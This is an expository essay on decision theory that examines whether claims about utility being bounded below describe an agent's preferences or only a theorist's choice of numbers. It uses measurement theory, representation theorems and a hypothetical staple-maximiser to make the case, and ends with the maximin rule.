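# Unbounded utility, ordinal comparison and outcomes with no worst case

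## Rankings, utility numbers and lower bounds

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices fit together with its beliefs and desires. One of its main tools is the utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Writers often describe how low these numbers go as well as their order. In *A system of infinite ethics*, a proposal for comparing universes with infinitely many inhabitants, Chantiel stipulates that each inhabitant's satisfaction with life lies between 0 and 1. Someone else might hold that an agent's utility has no lower limit, so that for any number, some outcome scores lower. Another writer might claim that utility has a lower limit of zero, although no outcome scores exactly zero.

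A theorist assigns utility numbers based on the agent's preferences, and usually has a good deal of freedom in choosing them. A claim about a lower limit on utility might therefore be about the agent, or only about the theorist's choice of numbers. To find out which, one has to ask what fact about the agent would make the claim true, and how the agent would differ if it were false.

### Outcomes, rankings, utilities and lotteries

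An outcome is a way things could turn out, specified in every respect the agent cares about. If a traveller cares only about where she spends her holiday, a holiday in Cardiff is an outcome, and the weather in Lima is not part of it. A preference ranking orders the outcomes from worse to better, possibly with ties. The traveller might put Amsterdam lowest, then Bangkok, then Cardiff. A utility function assigns real numbers to outcomes so that a preferred outcome gets a higher number, such as 0, 1 and 2 for the three cities. A lottery is a list of outcomes with probabilities that sum to one, such as a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. A lottery with finitely many outcomes, like this one, is called a simple lottery.

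The cities come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), which also says that an ordering must be complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if Bangkok is at least as good as Amsterdam, and Cardiff is at least as good as Bangkok, then Cardiff is at least as good as Amsterdam. Philosophers dispute both conditions. It is far from obvious that a reasonable person must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. Suppose someone is willing to swap Amsterdam for Bangkok and Bangkok for Cardiff, yet strictly prefers Amsterdam to Cardiff. She will make both swaps and then pay to get Amsterdam back, ending up where she started but with less money. Arguments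 about lower limits normally assume both conditions.

Some economists identify a preference with a disposition to choose, while most philosophers take it to be a judgement that one thing is more desirable than another, which explains the choice. On either view preference is comparative, so any claim about how low utility goes has to rest on facts of the form "this over that".

When there are finitely many outcomes, or infinitely many that can be listed as a first, a second, a third and so on, a utility function exists exactly when the ranking is complete and transitive. For larger collections, a complete and transitive ranking may have no utility function. For example, an agent might rank bundles of two continuously divisible goods by the amount of the first good, using the second only to break ties. Her ranking is complete and transitive, but no assignment of real numbers fits it. Each amount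 of the first good would need its own interval of the number line for the bundles that differ only in the second good, and there are more possible amounts than the line has room for separate intervals. Speaking of "the agent's utility" therefore assumes that real numbers can represent the agent's ranking.

### Worst outcomes, infima and minus infinity

People who say that utility does or does not "bottom out" may mean any of several things, and three small sets of numbers are enough to distinguish them.

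Suppose first that an agent's outcomes have utilities 0, 1 and 2. The outcome with utility 0 is a worst outcome, meaning that no other outcome is worse, though others could tie with it. A lower bound of a set of utilities is a number no higher than any utility in the set. Here, −5 and 0 are both lower bounds, and 0 is the greatest lower bound, or infimum. An infimum is called attained when some outcome has that utility, as one does here.

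Now suppose an agent has infinitely many outcomes, with utilities 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. No outcome is worst, because for each outcome with utility 1/n there is a worse one with utility 1/(n + 1). The infimum is still 0. Every utility is above 0, and no positive number c is a lower bound, because 1/n is less than c once n is larger than 1/c. The infimum is not attained, since no outcome has utility 0. Someone who says that an agent's utility has the limit zero though no outcome scores zero is describing a set like this one.

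With utilities −1, −2, −3 and so on, there is again no worst outcome, but this time there is no finite lower bound either, because for any number, some utility in the set is lower. Utility of this kind is unbounded below. Utility is unbounded above if it has no finite upper bound. Utility can be bounded below even when there is no worst outcome, as with 1, 1/2, 1/3, ..., where every utility is above 0 but none is the lowest. This can happen only with infinitely many outcomes, because a finite ranking always has a lowest outcome.

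Mathematicians often write that the infimum of −1, −2, −3, ... "is minus infinity". This is shorthand for saying that no finite infimum exists. It does not add an outcome to the set, and every outcome in the set has a finite utility. By contrast, a theory on which a particular outcome, such as damnation, has a utility of minus infinity does not meet the definition of a utility function, because minus infinity is not a real number. Such a theory also gives the agent a worst outcome, which an agent with utilities −1, −2, −3, ... does not have.

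The difference affects the expected utility of a lottery, which is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. If damnation has utility minus infinity and every other outcome has a finite utility, any lottery that gives damnation a positive probability has an expected utility of minus infinity. A one-in-a-million risk of damnation then has the same expected utility as a near-certainty of it. If the utilities are instead −1, −2, −3, ..., every lottery with finitely many possible outcomes has a finite expected utility.

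### Which rescalings leave the facts alone

The numbers 0, 1 and 2 represent the traveller's ranking, but −1000, 3 and 3.5 would do so equally well. Utility is ordinal when only the order of the numbers matters, so any rescaling that keeps larger numbers larger (a strictly increasing one) is as good as the original. With cardinal utility, ratios of differences also carry information, so the only rescalings allowed are those that replace every utility u with au + b, where a and b are constants and a is positive, which changes only the unit and the zero.

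Suppose a traveller's cardinal utilities for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff are 0, 3/4 and 1. The step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is then three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff. Multiplying the utilities by 4 and adding 1 gives 1, 4 and 5, with steps of 3 and 1, so the ratio is unchanged. Cubing the original utilities gives 0, 27/64 and 1, which preserves their order because cubing is strictly increasing, but makes the first step smaller than the second. An ordinal theorist may cube the numbers because only their order matters, but a cardinal theorist must also preserve the ratio between steps. The cardinal theorist must therefore explain what about the traveller makes that ratio three to one, and the standard explanation appeals to her choices between lotteries.

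Comparing lotteries by expected utility generally requires more than a ranking of their outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory compares an even chance of utilities 2 and 4, which has an expectation of 3, with an even chance of utilities 0 and 5, which has an expectation of 2.5. If the numbers are ordinal, the 5 can be raised to 10, because it was already the highest of the four. The second lottery then has an expectation of 5 and comes out ahead. The agent ranks the outcomes the same way in both cases, so the choice of numbers determines which lottery has the higher expected utility.

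Measurement theory, the study of when numbers can represent relations among things, turns this observation into a general test. A statement about a scale is meaningful if it stays true under every rescaling the scale allows, and it reports an artefact if some allowed rescaling makes it false. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out that an object at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 30, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary and does not mark an absence of temperature. Converting the two readings to Fahrenheit, by multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, gives 140 and 86, a ratio of about 1.6. *Measurement and Measurement Theory* generalises that no claim of the form "yesterday was n times as warm as today" is meaningful on scales like these. Ratios of temperature differences, however, stay the same after conversion. The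 rise from 30 to 60 degrees Celsius is twice the rise from 30 to 45, and in Fahrenheit the rises are 54 and 27 degrees.

Cardinal utility allows exactly the same rescalings as Celsius and Fahrenheit. Ordinal utility is more like the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, which numbers minerals from 1 to 10 by order alone. The psychophysicist S. S. Stevens classified scales by their permitted transformations in 1946. His classification became widely accepted, though some people disagreed that all of his scale types counted as measurement. The physicist Norman Campbell held that an ordering alone does not justify using sums and ratios. His warning applies to utility whether or not an ordering counts as measurement. Some philosophers also doubt that every statement which survives rescaling is thereby meaningful. It is harder to dispute that if a statement becomes false when a theorist relabels the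 same preferences in a permitted way, it was not a statement about those preferences.

Ratios of utility differences have no definite meaning until someone supplies a standard for them. Ernst Mach discussed the same problem in the history of physics in 1896. Thermometric fluids expand at different rates as they warm, and the rates are not proportional to one another. Mach argued that there is no fact about which fluid expands evenly with temperature until someone picks a standard fluid, because "equal intervals of temperature" has no definite application before then.

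The opening puzzle's claim that utility has a lower limit of zero fails the test. Both ordinal and cardinal utility allow adding 7 to every number, which turns a lower limit of zero into a lower limit of 7 without changing the agent, so the choice of zero is a convention. The more interesting claim is that some finite lower limit exists, and whether it passes depends on which rescalings are allowed.

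### How utility under certainty became ordinal

Before utility became an index of preference, Jeremy Bentham treated pleasure as a quantity that could be measured and compared between people, and William Stanley Jevons gave Bentham's calculus a mathematical form (Caldini 2020, *On the notion of measurable utility*). Francis Edgeworth proposed a unit, the smallest increment of pleasure that a person can notice, but nobody managed to carry out the measurements.

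Around 1900 Vilfredo Pareto showed that much of economics could do without measurable amounts of utility. According to the book chapter *Ordinal Utility*, Pareto took preference as the basic notion and utility as a numerical index of it. This approach was attractive because it suited the theory of consumer demand. An economist can describe a shopper by indifference curves, each of which joins bundles of goods that she likes equally well. The slope of a curve gives the rate at which she would trade one good for the other, and that rate does not depend on the numbers attached to the curves. For example, if x and y are the amounts of two goods and utility is xy, she will give up the second good for a little more of the first at a rate of y/x. If utility is (xy)² instead, the rate is still y/x. The older notion of marginal utility, the extra utility from one more unit of a good, does change when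 the numbers are squared, but demand theory turned out not to need it.

Franz Čuhel and Ludwig von Mises independently reached an ordinal view in Austria during a debate between 1907 and 1912 over Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk's idea that utility has a unit. Kawamata's *The Rise and Fall of Ordinalism* relates that Lionel Robbins later defended ordinalism on methodological grounds, and that it became dominant along with general equilibrium theory, the study of how prices balance supply and demand in all markets at once. Ordinalism was the mainstream view by 1950.

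The historian Ivan Moscati thinks the familiar account, in which economists began as cardinalists and later gave up cardinal utility, is wrong or at least anachronistic. Bocconi University's *Were Jevons, Menger and Walras Really Cardinalists* summarises his argument that, in the classical view, measuring something meant finding its ratio to a unit, as with a length in metres. This requires more than cardinal utility in today's sense provides. In *How cardinal utility entered economic analysis* (2013), Moscati argues that the modern notion emerged between 1909 and 1944, in the middle of the ordinal revolution. It grew out of Pareto's question of whether people can rank *changes* from one combination of goods to another, as well as the combinations themselves.

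An agent who knows what each option will lead to needs only an ordinal ranking to choose the best available outcome, and no strictly increasing rescaling of utility changes which outcome that is. Maurice Allais, one of the main defenders of cardinal utility, conceded that an ordinal theory could fully describe general equilibrium. According to Caldini, Allais objected that economists also wanted theories of risk and insurance, and he thought a ranking was not enough for those.

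## Why a ranking of outcomes does not settle whether utility is bounded

An ordinal theorist may replace an agent's utility function with any other that orders the outcomes the same way. If a finite lower limit on utility is a fact about the agent, all of these functions should have one. They all do if the agent has a worst outcome, but otherwise the theorist can choose between a function with a lower limit and one without.

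### Squeezing utility into a bounded range

Let u be any utility function for an agent's ranking. The arctangent function, arctan, is strictly increasing, and its values all lie between −π/2 and π/2. If the agent prefers x to y, then u(x) is greater than u(y), so arctan(u(x)) is greater than arctan(u(y)). If she is indifferent between them, the two arctan values are equal. So arctan(u) is also a utility function for her ranking, and it is bounded above and below. Every ranking that has a utility function therefore has a bounded one.

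Theorists use this kind of transformation for convenience. The proofs in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (2026), which concern infinite streams of utilities, start by using a strictly increasing function to map the relevant set of real numbers into the interval between 0 and 1. One proof deals with a set of numbers that is well ordered, meaning that every non-empty part of it has a lowest member. The mapping preserves this property because it depends only on order. If the original numbers had no upper limit, the mapped numbers do have one, but this does not affect the proof.

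### Stretching utility until it has no lower limit

Suppose the agent has a worst outcome, w. Every outcome x is at least as good as w, so u(x) is at least u(w) whichever utility function u the theorist picks. Therefore u(w) is a lower bound, even if the theorist sets it at minus a billion.

Suppose there is no worst outcome. Let v be any bounded utility function, such as arctan(u), and let m be its infimum. No outcome has utility m. If some outcome x did, there would be a worse outcome y with v(y) < m, so m would not be a lower bound.

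So v(x) − m is positive for every outcome x and therefore has a logarithm. Subtracting a constant and taking logarithms both preserve order, so log(v − m) is another utility function for the same ranking. It is also unbounded below. Since m is the greatest lower bound of v, m + 10⁻⁵⁰ is not a lower bound, and some outcome x has v(x) below it. For that outcome, v(x) − m is less than 10⁻⁵⁰, so its base-10 logarithm is less than −50. The same argument works for any number in place of −50.

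Among rankings that have a utility function, then, a ranking has one that is unbounded below exactly when it has no worst outcome.

Applying the same argument to the reversed ranking shows that a ranking has a utility function that is unbounded above exactly when it has no best outcome. One such function is −log(M − v), where M is the least upper bound of v. If the ranking has neither a worst nor a best outcome, the sum of the two logarithmic functions is a utility function that is unbounded in both directions. The theorist can then choose a utility function that is bounded at both ends, at either end alone, or at neither.

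By definition, an ordinal utility function only has to give preferred outcomes higher numbers, so a rescaling only has to be defined for the numbers that outcomes actually have. The function log(t − m) is therefore permissible when every outcome has a utility above m, even though it is undefined when t is m or less. Textbooks often state a narrower rule, which allows any strictly increasing function defined on all the real numbers. Under that rule, no rescaling could make a bounded-below utility function unbounded below, because the rescaled value of m would always be a finite lower bound. But arctan is defined on all the real numbers, so the rule would let us turn utilities of −1, −2, −3, ... into bounded ones and forbid us from turning them back. That cannot be right if both sets of numbers represent the same preferences.

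### An example with numbers

Suppose an agent's outcomes are a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, each worse than the one before. Let v be a utility function that represents this ranking and has infimum 3. Then log₁₀(v − 3) and its arctangent represent the same ranking. Of the three functions, only log₁₀(v − 3) is unbounded, because it falls without limit as v approaches 3.

| Outcome | v | log(v − 3) | arctan(log(v − 3)) |
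|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 3.1 | −1 | −0.785 |
| a₂ | 3.01 | −2 | −1.107 |
| a₃ | 3.001 | −3 | −1.249 |
| a₄ | 3.0001 | −4 | −1.326 |

The numbers in the v column approach 3 without reaching it. The logarithms have no finite lower bound. The arctangents are bounded, with an infimum of −π/2, or about −1.571.

The three columns agree on every comparison between outcomes, so for an ordinal theorist they describe one agent. Each step down brings a loss of the same size in the logarithm column, while in the v column the losses shrink almost to zero. Taking this as a difference between agents would mean reading the size of a loss as how strongly the agent feels, and a ranking contains no information about that. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, make the same point about preference relations in general, which record how an individual orders the alternatives but not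 the intensity of her feelings.

Now add an outcome z that is worse than every aₙ. In the v column, z can have the number 3, or 2. In the logarithm column, no number works for z, because it would have to be lower than −1, −2, −3 and so on. The theorist can no longer use that column, and every utility function for the enlarged ranking is bounded below. Here the change comes from the agent's preferences, which now include a worst outcome.

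### Which statements pass the test

"There is no worst outcome" passes measurement theory's test for meaningfulness because it depends only on the ranking. "Utility is unbounded below" fails because it is true of the logarithm column and false of the other two. "The infimum is 0" also fails, both because adding a constant changes the infimum and because the logarithm column has no finite infimum.

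A claim about all of an agent's utility functions does not depend on which one the theorist uses. One such claim is "At least one utility function for this ranking is bounded below." This is true of every ranking that has a utility function, so it gives no information about the particular agent. "Every utility function for this ranking is bounded below" is true if the agent has a worst outcome and false otherwise, so it is simpler to say whether the agent has one.

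The claim that some outcome attains the infimum does pass the test, because it is true of every utility function that represents the agent's ranking if she has a worst outcome, and of none if she does not. So if someone correctly says that her utility approaches a lower limit without ever reaching it, "without ever reaching it" means that she has no worst outcome, which is a fact about her, but the limit itself comes from the choice of scale.

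This also affects stipulations like Chantiel's, on which satisfaction with life lies between 0 and 1. If the numbers represented only the order of outcomes, the stipulation would exclude nobody whose ranking has a utility function. It can exclude someone only if the numbers represent more than order, and choices between lotteries might provide that extra information.

### Rankings of countably many outcomes

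All of this applies only to rankings that have a utility function. A complete and transitive ranking always has one when the outcomes are countable, meaning that they are finite in number or can be put in a single list. Fishburn (1970) proves this in *Utility Theory for Decision Making* by assigning utilities to the outcomes one at a time.

First put outcomes into classes, so that the agent is indifferent between any two outcomes in the same class. List the classes in any order as c₁, c₂, c₃, ..., and separately list all the fractions, which are also countable. Give c₁ the number 0. On reaching the nth class, compare it with the classes already numbered:

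- If it is better than all of them, give it the number n.
- If it is worse than all of them, give it −n.
- Otherwise it falls between two neighbours, and it gets the first fraction on the list that lies strictly between their numbers.

Suppose c₂ is better than c₁, c₃ is worse than both, and c₄ falls between c₁ and c₂. Then c₁, c₂ and c₃ get 0, 2 and −3, and c₄ gets some fraction between 0 and 2. Such a fraction always exists because there is one between any two different numbers. Any two classes have their numbers after finitely many steps, and the method never revises a number, so the numbers rank every pair correctly.

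The rule for new lowest classes agrees with the earlier result. If there is no worst outcome, a class worse than all the earlier ones always appears later in the list and gets −n for some larger n, so the numbers fall below any limit. If there is a worst outcome, its class appears somewhere on the list, and no later class gets a lower number. The theorist can also keep all the utilities between −1 and 1 by giving each new lowest class the number halfway between −1 and the lowest number so far, and each new highest class the number halfway between the highest number so far and 1.

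The theorem covers some rankings that look awkward, such as one in Fishburn's exercises. The outcomes are pairs of a positive whole number n and a fraction q from 0 to 1, and the agent ranks them by n, using q only to break ties. The utility n + q/2 represents this ranking because it is always less than n + 1, the lowest utility a pair with a higher n can have. The sum n + q would give (1, 1) and (2, 0) the same utility, although the agent prefers (2, 0).

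If the fraction comes first and the whole number breaks ties, a formula is harder to find, because no fraction has a next one up. A utility function still exists. One way to build it is to list the fractions, give the first an interval of length 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, and arrange the intervals along the number line by the size of their fractions. The lengths add up to 1, so the intervals fit between 0 and 1. Pairs that share a fraction go inside its interval, in the order of their whole numbers.

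### Larger collections of outcomes

The amounts of a continuously divisible good are not countable, so no list includes all of them. An agent who simply wants more of the good still has a utility function, because the amount itself can serve as the utility. It helps that the fractions are countable and that there is one between any two amounts.

*Order-theoretic models for decision-making* (2024) distinguishes two ways to turn this into a general condition. Georg Cantor's condition requires a countable set D of outcomes such that, whenever the agent prefers y to x, some member of D lies strictly between them. Gerard Debreu's condition is weaker because it also allows that member to tie with x or y. If an agent ranks the whole numbers by size, Cantor's condition fails because nothing lies strictly between 1 and 2, but Debreu's holds because D can contain all the whole numbers. Any ranking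 of countably many outcomes likewise meets Debreu's condition, since D can contain every outcome. A complete and transitive ranking has a utility function exactly when it meets Debreu's condition.

The condition is enough because we can use D to construct a utility function. List the members of D and give them weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Let u(x) be the total weight of the members of D that are worse than x, plus the total weight of the members that are no better than x. Neither total can fall as outcomes get better, and outcomes the agent is indifferent between get the same utility. Now suppose the agent prefers y to x, and d is a member of D between them, possibly tied with one of them. If d is worse than y, its weight is in the first total for y but not for x. If d ties with y, then d is better than x, so its weight is in the second total for y but not for x. Either way, u(y) is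 greater than u(x). All these utilities lie between 0 and 2, so u is bounded without using arctan.

Fishburn proves that a condition of this kind is also necessary by starting from a utility function and building D. Only countably many intervals have fractions as endpoints. For each of these intervals that contains the utility of some outcome, Fishburn puts one such outcome in D. These outcomes separate x from y whenever another outcome has a utility strictly between theirs. The remaining cases are gaps, where two outcomes have different utilities and no outcome has a utility in between. Gaps do not overlap, and each contains a fraction, so there are only countably many. Adding an outcome from each edge of each gap completes D.

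Fishburn regretted that the condition has no simple intuitive meaning. For bundles of goods, though, he gives assumptions that are easier to judge and that together guarantee a utility function. The ranking must be complete and transitive, and a bundle with more of some goods and no less of any other must be better. The last assumption concerns blends, which are weighted averages of the quantities in two bundles and involve no chance. If y is better than x and worse than z, some blend of x and z must be worse than y and another must be better than y.

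### Why the lexicographic ordering has no utility function

The agent who ranks bundles by the first good, using the second only to break ties, has lexicographic preferences, named after the way dictionaries order words. She always prefers more, but her preferences violate the assumption about blends. She ranks the bundles (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) in that order, from worst to best. Any blend of (0, 0) with even a little (1, 1) contains some of the first good, so she prefers it to (0, 1).

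Preferences that fail that assumption may still have a utility function, because Fishburn's assumptions are sufficient but not necessary. But Dean proves in the lecture slides *Utility Maximization 2* that there is none here, even when the second good comes in only two amounts, 1 and 2. If u were a utility function, each amount a of the first good would have its own interval from u(a, 1) to u(a, 2). These intervals could not overlap, because the agent prefers (b, 1) to (a, 2) whenever b is greater than a. Each interval would therefore contain a different fraction. But there are uncountably many real amounts a and only countably many fractions, so no such u exists.

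The proof does not depend on the plane of all bundles extending forever in every direction. *Continuous Representations of Preferences by Means of Two Continuous Functions* (2024) discusses the lexicographic ordering of pairs of numbers strictly between 0 and 1, which also has no utility function. Applying arctan to each coordinate maps the whole plane into an open square like this one without changing how any two pairs compare. Neither the plane nor the open square has a worst or best outcome. If the edges of the square are included, (0, 0) is the worst outcome and (1, 1) the best, but Dean's argument still applies.

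Fishburn gives an example in which the outcomes are the numbers from −1 to 1. The agent prefers numbers farther from 0, and if two numbers are equally far from 0, she prefers the positive one. So 0 is the worst outcome and 1 is the best. For each positive x, no outcome ranks between x and −x. A set D that met Debreu's condition would therefore have to contain x or −x for every positive x up to 1, so it could not be countable. This means the agent has no utility function, and it makes no sense to ask whether her utility is bounded below, even though she has a worst outcome.

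The trouble comes from requiring utilities to be real numbers. In a number system that contains infinitesimals, there is a positive number ε smaller than 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Then x + εy orders the pairs (x, y) lexicographically, because no difference in y can make up for a difference in x. Such systems are called non-Archimedean, and Rizza obtains an uncountable family of simple utility functions of this type for the lexicographic plane. But claims about an infimum are even less secure in these systems. Among the real numbers, the infimum of 1, 1/2, 1/3, ... is 0. With infinitesimals, ε is also a lower bound, and doubling any positive infinitesimal gives a greater lower bound, so the sequence has no infimum.

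### When the agent cannot compare some outcomes

Real numbers can match an agent's preferences exactly only if those preferences are complete, meaning that she can compare any two outcomes. This is because any two real numbers are either equal or one is greater. When preferences are incomplete, economists sometimes use a weaker, one-way function called a Richter-Peleg representation, which gives a preferred outcome a higher number but can also give different numbers to outcomes between which the agent has no preference. *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences* (2025) gives two conditions that together are necessary and sufficient for such a representation to exist, and shows that they reduce to Debreu's condition when preferences are complete and transitive.

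If preferences are transitive but not complete, a countable set like Debreu's D is still sufficient for a one-way utility function to exist, but no longer necessary. Fishburn imagines an agent who prefers one real number to another only if it is larger by a whole number, so she prefers 3.5 to 1.5 but has no preference between 3.5 and 2. Using each number as its own utility gives a valid one-way function. But no countable set can serve as D, because for any such set there is some x such that neither x nor x + 1 is in it, and nothing else lies between those two in her preferences.

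The arctan construction works for one-way functions, and so does the logarithm when there is no worst outcome. The converse fails, because a one-way function can be unbounded below even when the agent has a worst outcome. Suppose an agent has infinitely many outcomes and cannot compare any two of them. Nothing is worse than any of them, so each counts as a worst outcome. Since she has no preferences between them, any assignment of numbers is a one-way function, including −1, −2, −3 and so on, which is unbounded below.

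## The staple-maximiser, and choice by the worst case when no outcome is worst

The staple-maximiser is a hypothetical agent that prefers more staples to fewer and cares about nothing else. It is a useful test case because counting staples is enough to rank its outcomes. Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, describes a better-known agent of the same kind, which always prefers the action it expects to lead to more paperclips. That agent has a definite utility function, the number of paperclips multiplied by the number of seconds each one lasts. The staple-maximiser has only a ranking, so a theorist may assign its outcomes any numbers that preserve their order.

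The number of staples, n, is one such numbering. So are n² and 1 − 1/(n + 1), the second of which rises towards 1 without reaching it. A function that rises up to a million staples and falls afterwards is not such a numbering, because it gives a million and one staples a lower number than a million, and the entry *Utility Functions* allows no exceptions to the order.

### Which numbers of staples are possible

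Whether the agent has a worst outcome depends partly on which outcomes it has to rank. The table gives four possibilities. "All" means that every utility function for the ranking has a finite bound at that end. "Some" means that the theorist can choose a function with or without such a bound. By the general proof, this happens exactly when the ranking has no last outcome at that end.

| Possible numbers of staples | Worst outcome | Best outcome | Functions bounded below | Functions bounded above |
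|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, ... | 0 | none | all | some |
| 0, 1, 2, ..., N | 0 | N | all | all |
| ..., −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, ... (debts allowed) | none | none | some | some |
| 0, 1, 2, ... and infinitely many | 0 | infinitely many | all | all |

If any finite number of staples is possible, the agent has a worst outcome but no best one, which can leave it unable to choose. Suppose it will receive as many staples as it writes on a form. Whatever number it writes, a higher one would have been better. Replacing the utility function n with the bounded function 1 − 1/(n + 1) does not help, because the new function ranks the options in the same way, and that ranking has no best option.

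A limit of N staples, perhaps because only so much metal is within reach, removes the problem. Every utility function is then bounded at both ends, even if N is too large for anyone to write down. But the agent has to know the limit. If it is sure that the supply of metal is finite, but for every N thinks that more than N staples might be possible, it still has to rank infinitely many outcomes: 0, 1, 2, and so on. So knowing that the universe is finite is not enough to put the agent in the second row of the table.

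If the agent cares about how many staples exist, owing three staples matters to it only if the debt changes that number. A world cannot contain fewer than zero staples, so negative numbers make sense only if the agent cares about its net holdings, meaning what it owns minus what it owes. In that case, it has no worst outcome if it can always borrow one more staple, but if lenders cap its debt at 500 staples, its worst outcome is a net holding of −500.

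With unlimited debts, the theorist has all four combinations of bounds to choose from:

- n has no bound at either end.
- 2ⁿ is bounded below by 0 and unbounded above.
- −2⁻ⁿ is unbounded below and bounded above by 0.
- n/(1 + |n|), where |n| is the size of n ignoring its sign, lies between −1 and 1.

These four functions assign −2, 1/4, −4 and −2/3 to a debt of two staples, and all of them rank it above a debt of three.

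Allowing an infinite number of staples gives the staple-maximiser a best outcome, provided it regards all infinite collections as equally good. The theorist can no longer use n as the utility of n staples, because the infinite outcome would need a utility greater than every n, and no real number is that large. The function 1 − 1/(n + 1) still works for the finite outcomes, and the infinite one can have any utility of 1 or more.

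### Worlds without staples

In three of the four rows, the worst outcome is a world with no staples. Very different worlds fit this description, including an empty universe, a world where billions of happy people hold their papers together with string, and a world where the same people are in constant pain. The staple-maximiser is indifferent between these worlds, so they count as one outcome for it. Anyone who ranks the world of pain below the world of string is using their own preferences rather than the staple-maximiser's.

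A ranking has no information about the size of a loss, so it gives no basis for calling the loss of the last staple a disaster for the agent, much worse than other losses. If utility is n, losing the last staple lowers utility by 1 and going from four staples to one lowers it by 3. If utility is 1 − 1/(n + 1), losing the last staple lowers it by 1/2 and going from four to one lowers it by only 3/10.

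Adding a minor preference can remove the worst outcome. Suppose an agent ranks worlds by staples first, but when two worlds have equally many staples, it prefers the one with fewer loose sheets of paper. It almost always agrees with the staple-maximiser. But a world with no staples and a thousand loose sheets is now worse than one with no staples and a hundred, and if there is no limit on paper, there is no worst outcome. With s staples and p sheets, the utility function s + 1/(p + 1) represents this ranking. Its infimum is 0, which no world attains. Its logarithm also represents the ranking but is unbounded below, and the base-10 logarithm gives a world with no staples and 999 sheets a value of −3. Whether a theorist can call this agent's utility unbounded below therefore depends on the less important of its two preferences, the one about paper.

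The way the agent measures staples can make a similar difference. Suppose it adds up the seconds that each staple lasts, as Yudkowsky's agent does with paperclips, over the whole history of the universe. If history so far contains 100 staple-seconds, and one staple still exists and will last for some further time, however short, every possible total is greater than 100. If time is infinitely divisible, there is no smallest total above 100, so the agent has no worst outcome. Its utility has an unattained infimum of 100 if utility is the total, and no finite infimum if utility is the logarithm of the amount by which the total exceeds 100. In the same circumstances, an agent that counts the staples that ever exist does have a worst outcome, which is that nobody makes any more.

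### The staple-minimiser

Reversing the staple-maximiser's ranking gives a staple-minimiser, which prefers fewer staples. If any finite number of staples is possible, the maximiser's worst outcome, no staples, is the minimiser's best, and the minimiser has no worst outcome because one more staple is always worse.

Two utility functions for this agent are −n, which is unbounded below, and 1/(n + 1), which has an unattained infimum of 0. Both rank outcomes in the same order, so the staple-minimiser's choices between known outcomes, however many we observe, cannot favour one function over the other.

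Now suppose that the universe could also contain infinitely many staples, and that the agent considers this worse than any finite number. The agent now has a worst outcome, so every real-valued utility function for the new ranking is bounded below. The function −n no longer works for the finite outcomes, because no real number is lower than all its values and so none can be assigned to the infinite outcome. The function 1/(n + 1) still works, and the theorist can give the infinite outcome a utility of 0, −1 or −1000.

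The agent still ranks finite numbers of staples as it did before. The claim that the staple-minimiser's utility is unbounded below therefore cannot be about this ranking, because the claim can become false while the ranking stays the same.

### When infinite numbers of staples can differ

Infinitely many staples is a single worst outcome only if the agent is indifferent between all infinite collections, and it might not be. Marginal Revolution's *On infinite ethics* (2026) reports a proposal by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord to measure infinite totals with hyperreal numbers, which can distinguish larger infinite totals from smaller ones. On this approach, 2 + 2 + 2 + ... comes to double 1 + 1 + 1 + ..., although both totals are infinite. A staple-minimiser that compared totals this way would consider two staples on each of infinitely many planets worse than one on each. Three on each would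 be worse still, and so on without end, so there would be no worst outcome.

If these are the only infinite outcomes, the ranking has a utility function that is unbounded below. The theorist can give n staples a utility of 1/(n + 1), and k staples per planet a utility of −k. One staple per planet is worse than every finite outcome, so the utilities of the finite outcomes are still bounded below in every such function.

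The agent might instead rank every way of putting a finite number of staples on each of planets 1, 2, 3 and so on. One natural method compares running totals, so that universe X counts as having more staples than universe Y if X's running total is higher from some planet onwards. Hyperreal totals built from running totals follow this principle, and no complete ranking that follows it can be represented by a real-valued utility function.

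To see why, take any list of universes. We can construct a universe with more staples than any of them by putting enough staples on each planet k to make the running total up to that planet higher than in each of the first k universes listed. Now suppose the staple-minimiser has a utility function, and choose a list of universes whose utilities get arbitrarily close to its infimum, or fall without limit if it has no finite infimum. The constructed universe is worse than every universe on this list, so its utility is lower than all of theirs. The infimum must therefore be finite, and the constructed universe's utility is no higher than it. Adding one staple to planet 1 makes this universe worse still, so its utility falls below the infimum, which is impossible.

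An agent like this has no worst outcome, but it also has no utility function, so its utility can't be called unbounded below. Describing how bad things can get for it requires either its ranking of outcomes or numbers other than the real numbers.

Hyperreal totals also depend on a choice that the staples don't determine. Marginal Revolution mentions that some hyperreals require choosing an "ultrafilter", which here is a rule that settles comparisons when neither running total stays ahead. Suppose one universe has a staple on each odd-numbered planet and another has a staple on each even-numbered planet. The running totals are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, ... and 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, .... After each odd planet the first total is one higher, and after each even planet the totals are equal. Depending on the ultrafilter, the universes tie or the first has exactly one more staple. A staple-minimiser with a complete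 ranking must compare these universes, but counting the staples doesn't determine the result. The essay *On infinite ethics*, cross-posted from the blog Hands and Cities, identifies how to value different infinite outcomes, and lotteries over them, as the hard problem of the subject. Deciding that any infinite number of staples is worse than any finite number does not solve that problem.

### The maximin rule

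A ranking of outcomes is sometimes enough for an agent to choose by, even when it does not know what each option will lead to. For such cases, the mathematician Abraham Wald proposed the rule now called maximin, which is to choose an option whose worst outcome is at least as good as that of every alternative. According to *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis*, Wald adapted the rule from John von Neumann's work on games, treating Nature as an opponent who will answer any choice with the worst result it allows. Sniedovich (2011), in *A Classical Decision Theoretic Perspective on Worst-Case Analysis*, treats worst-case analysis in general as an application of Wald's rule to decisions under "strict uncertainty", in which the agent has no probabilities.

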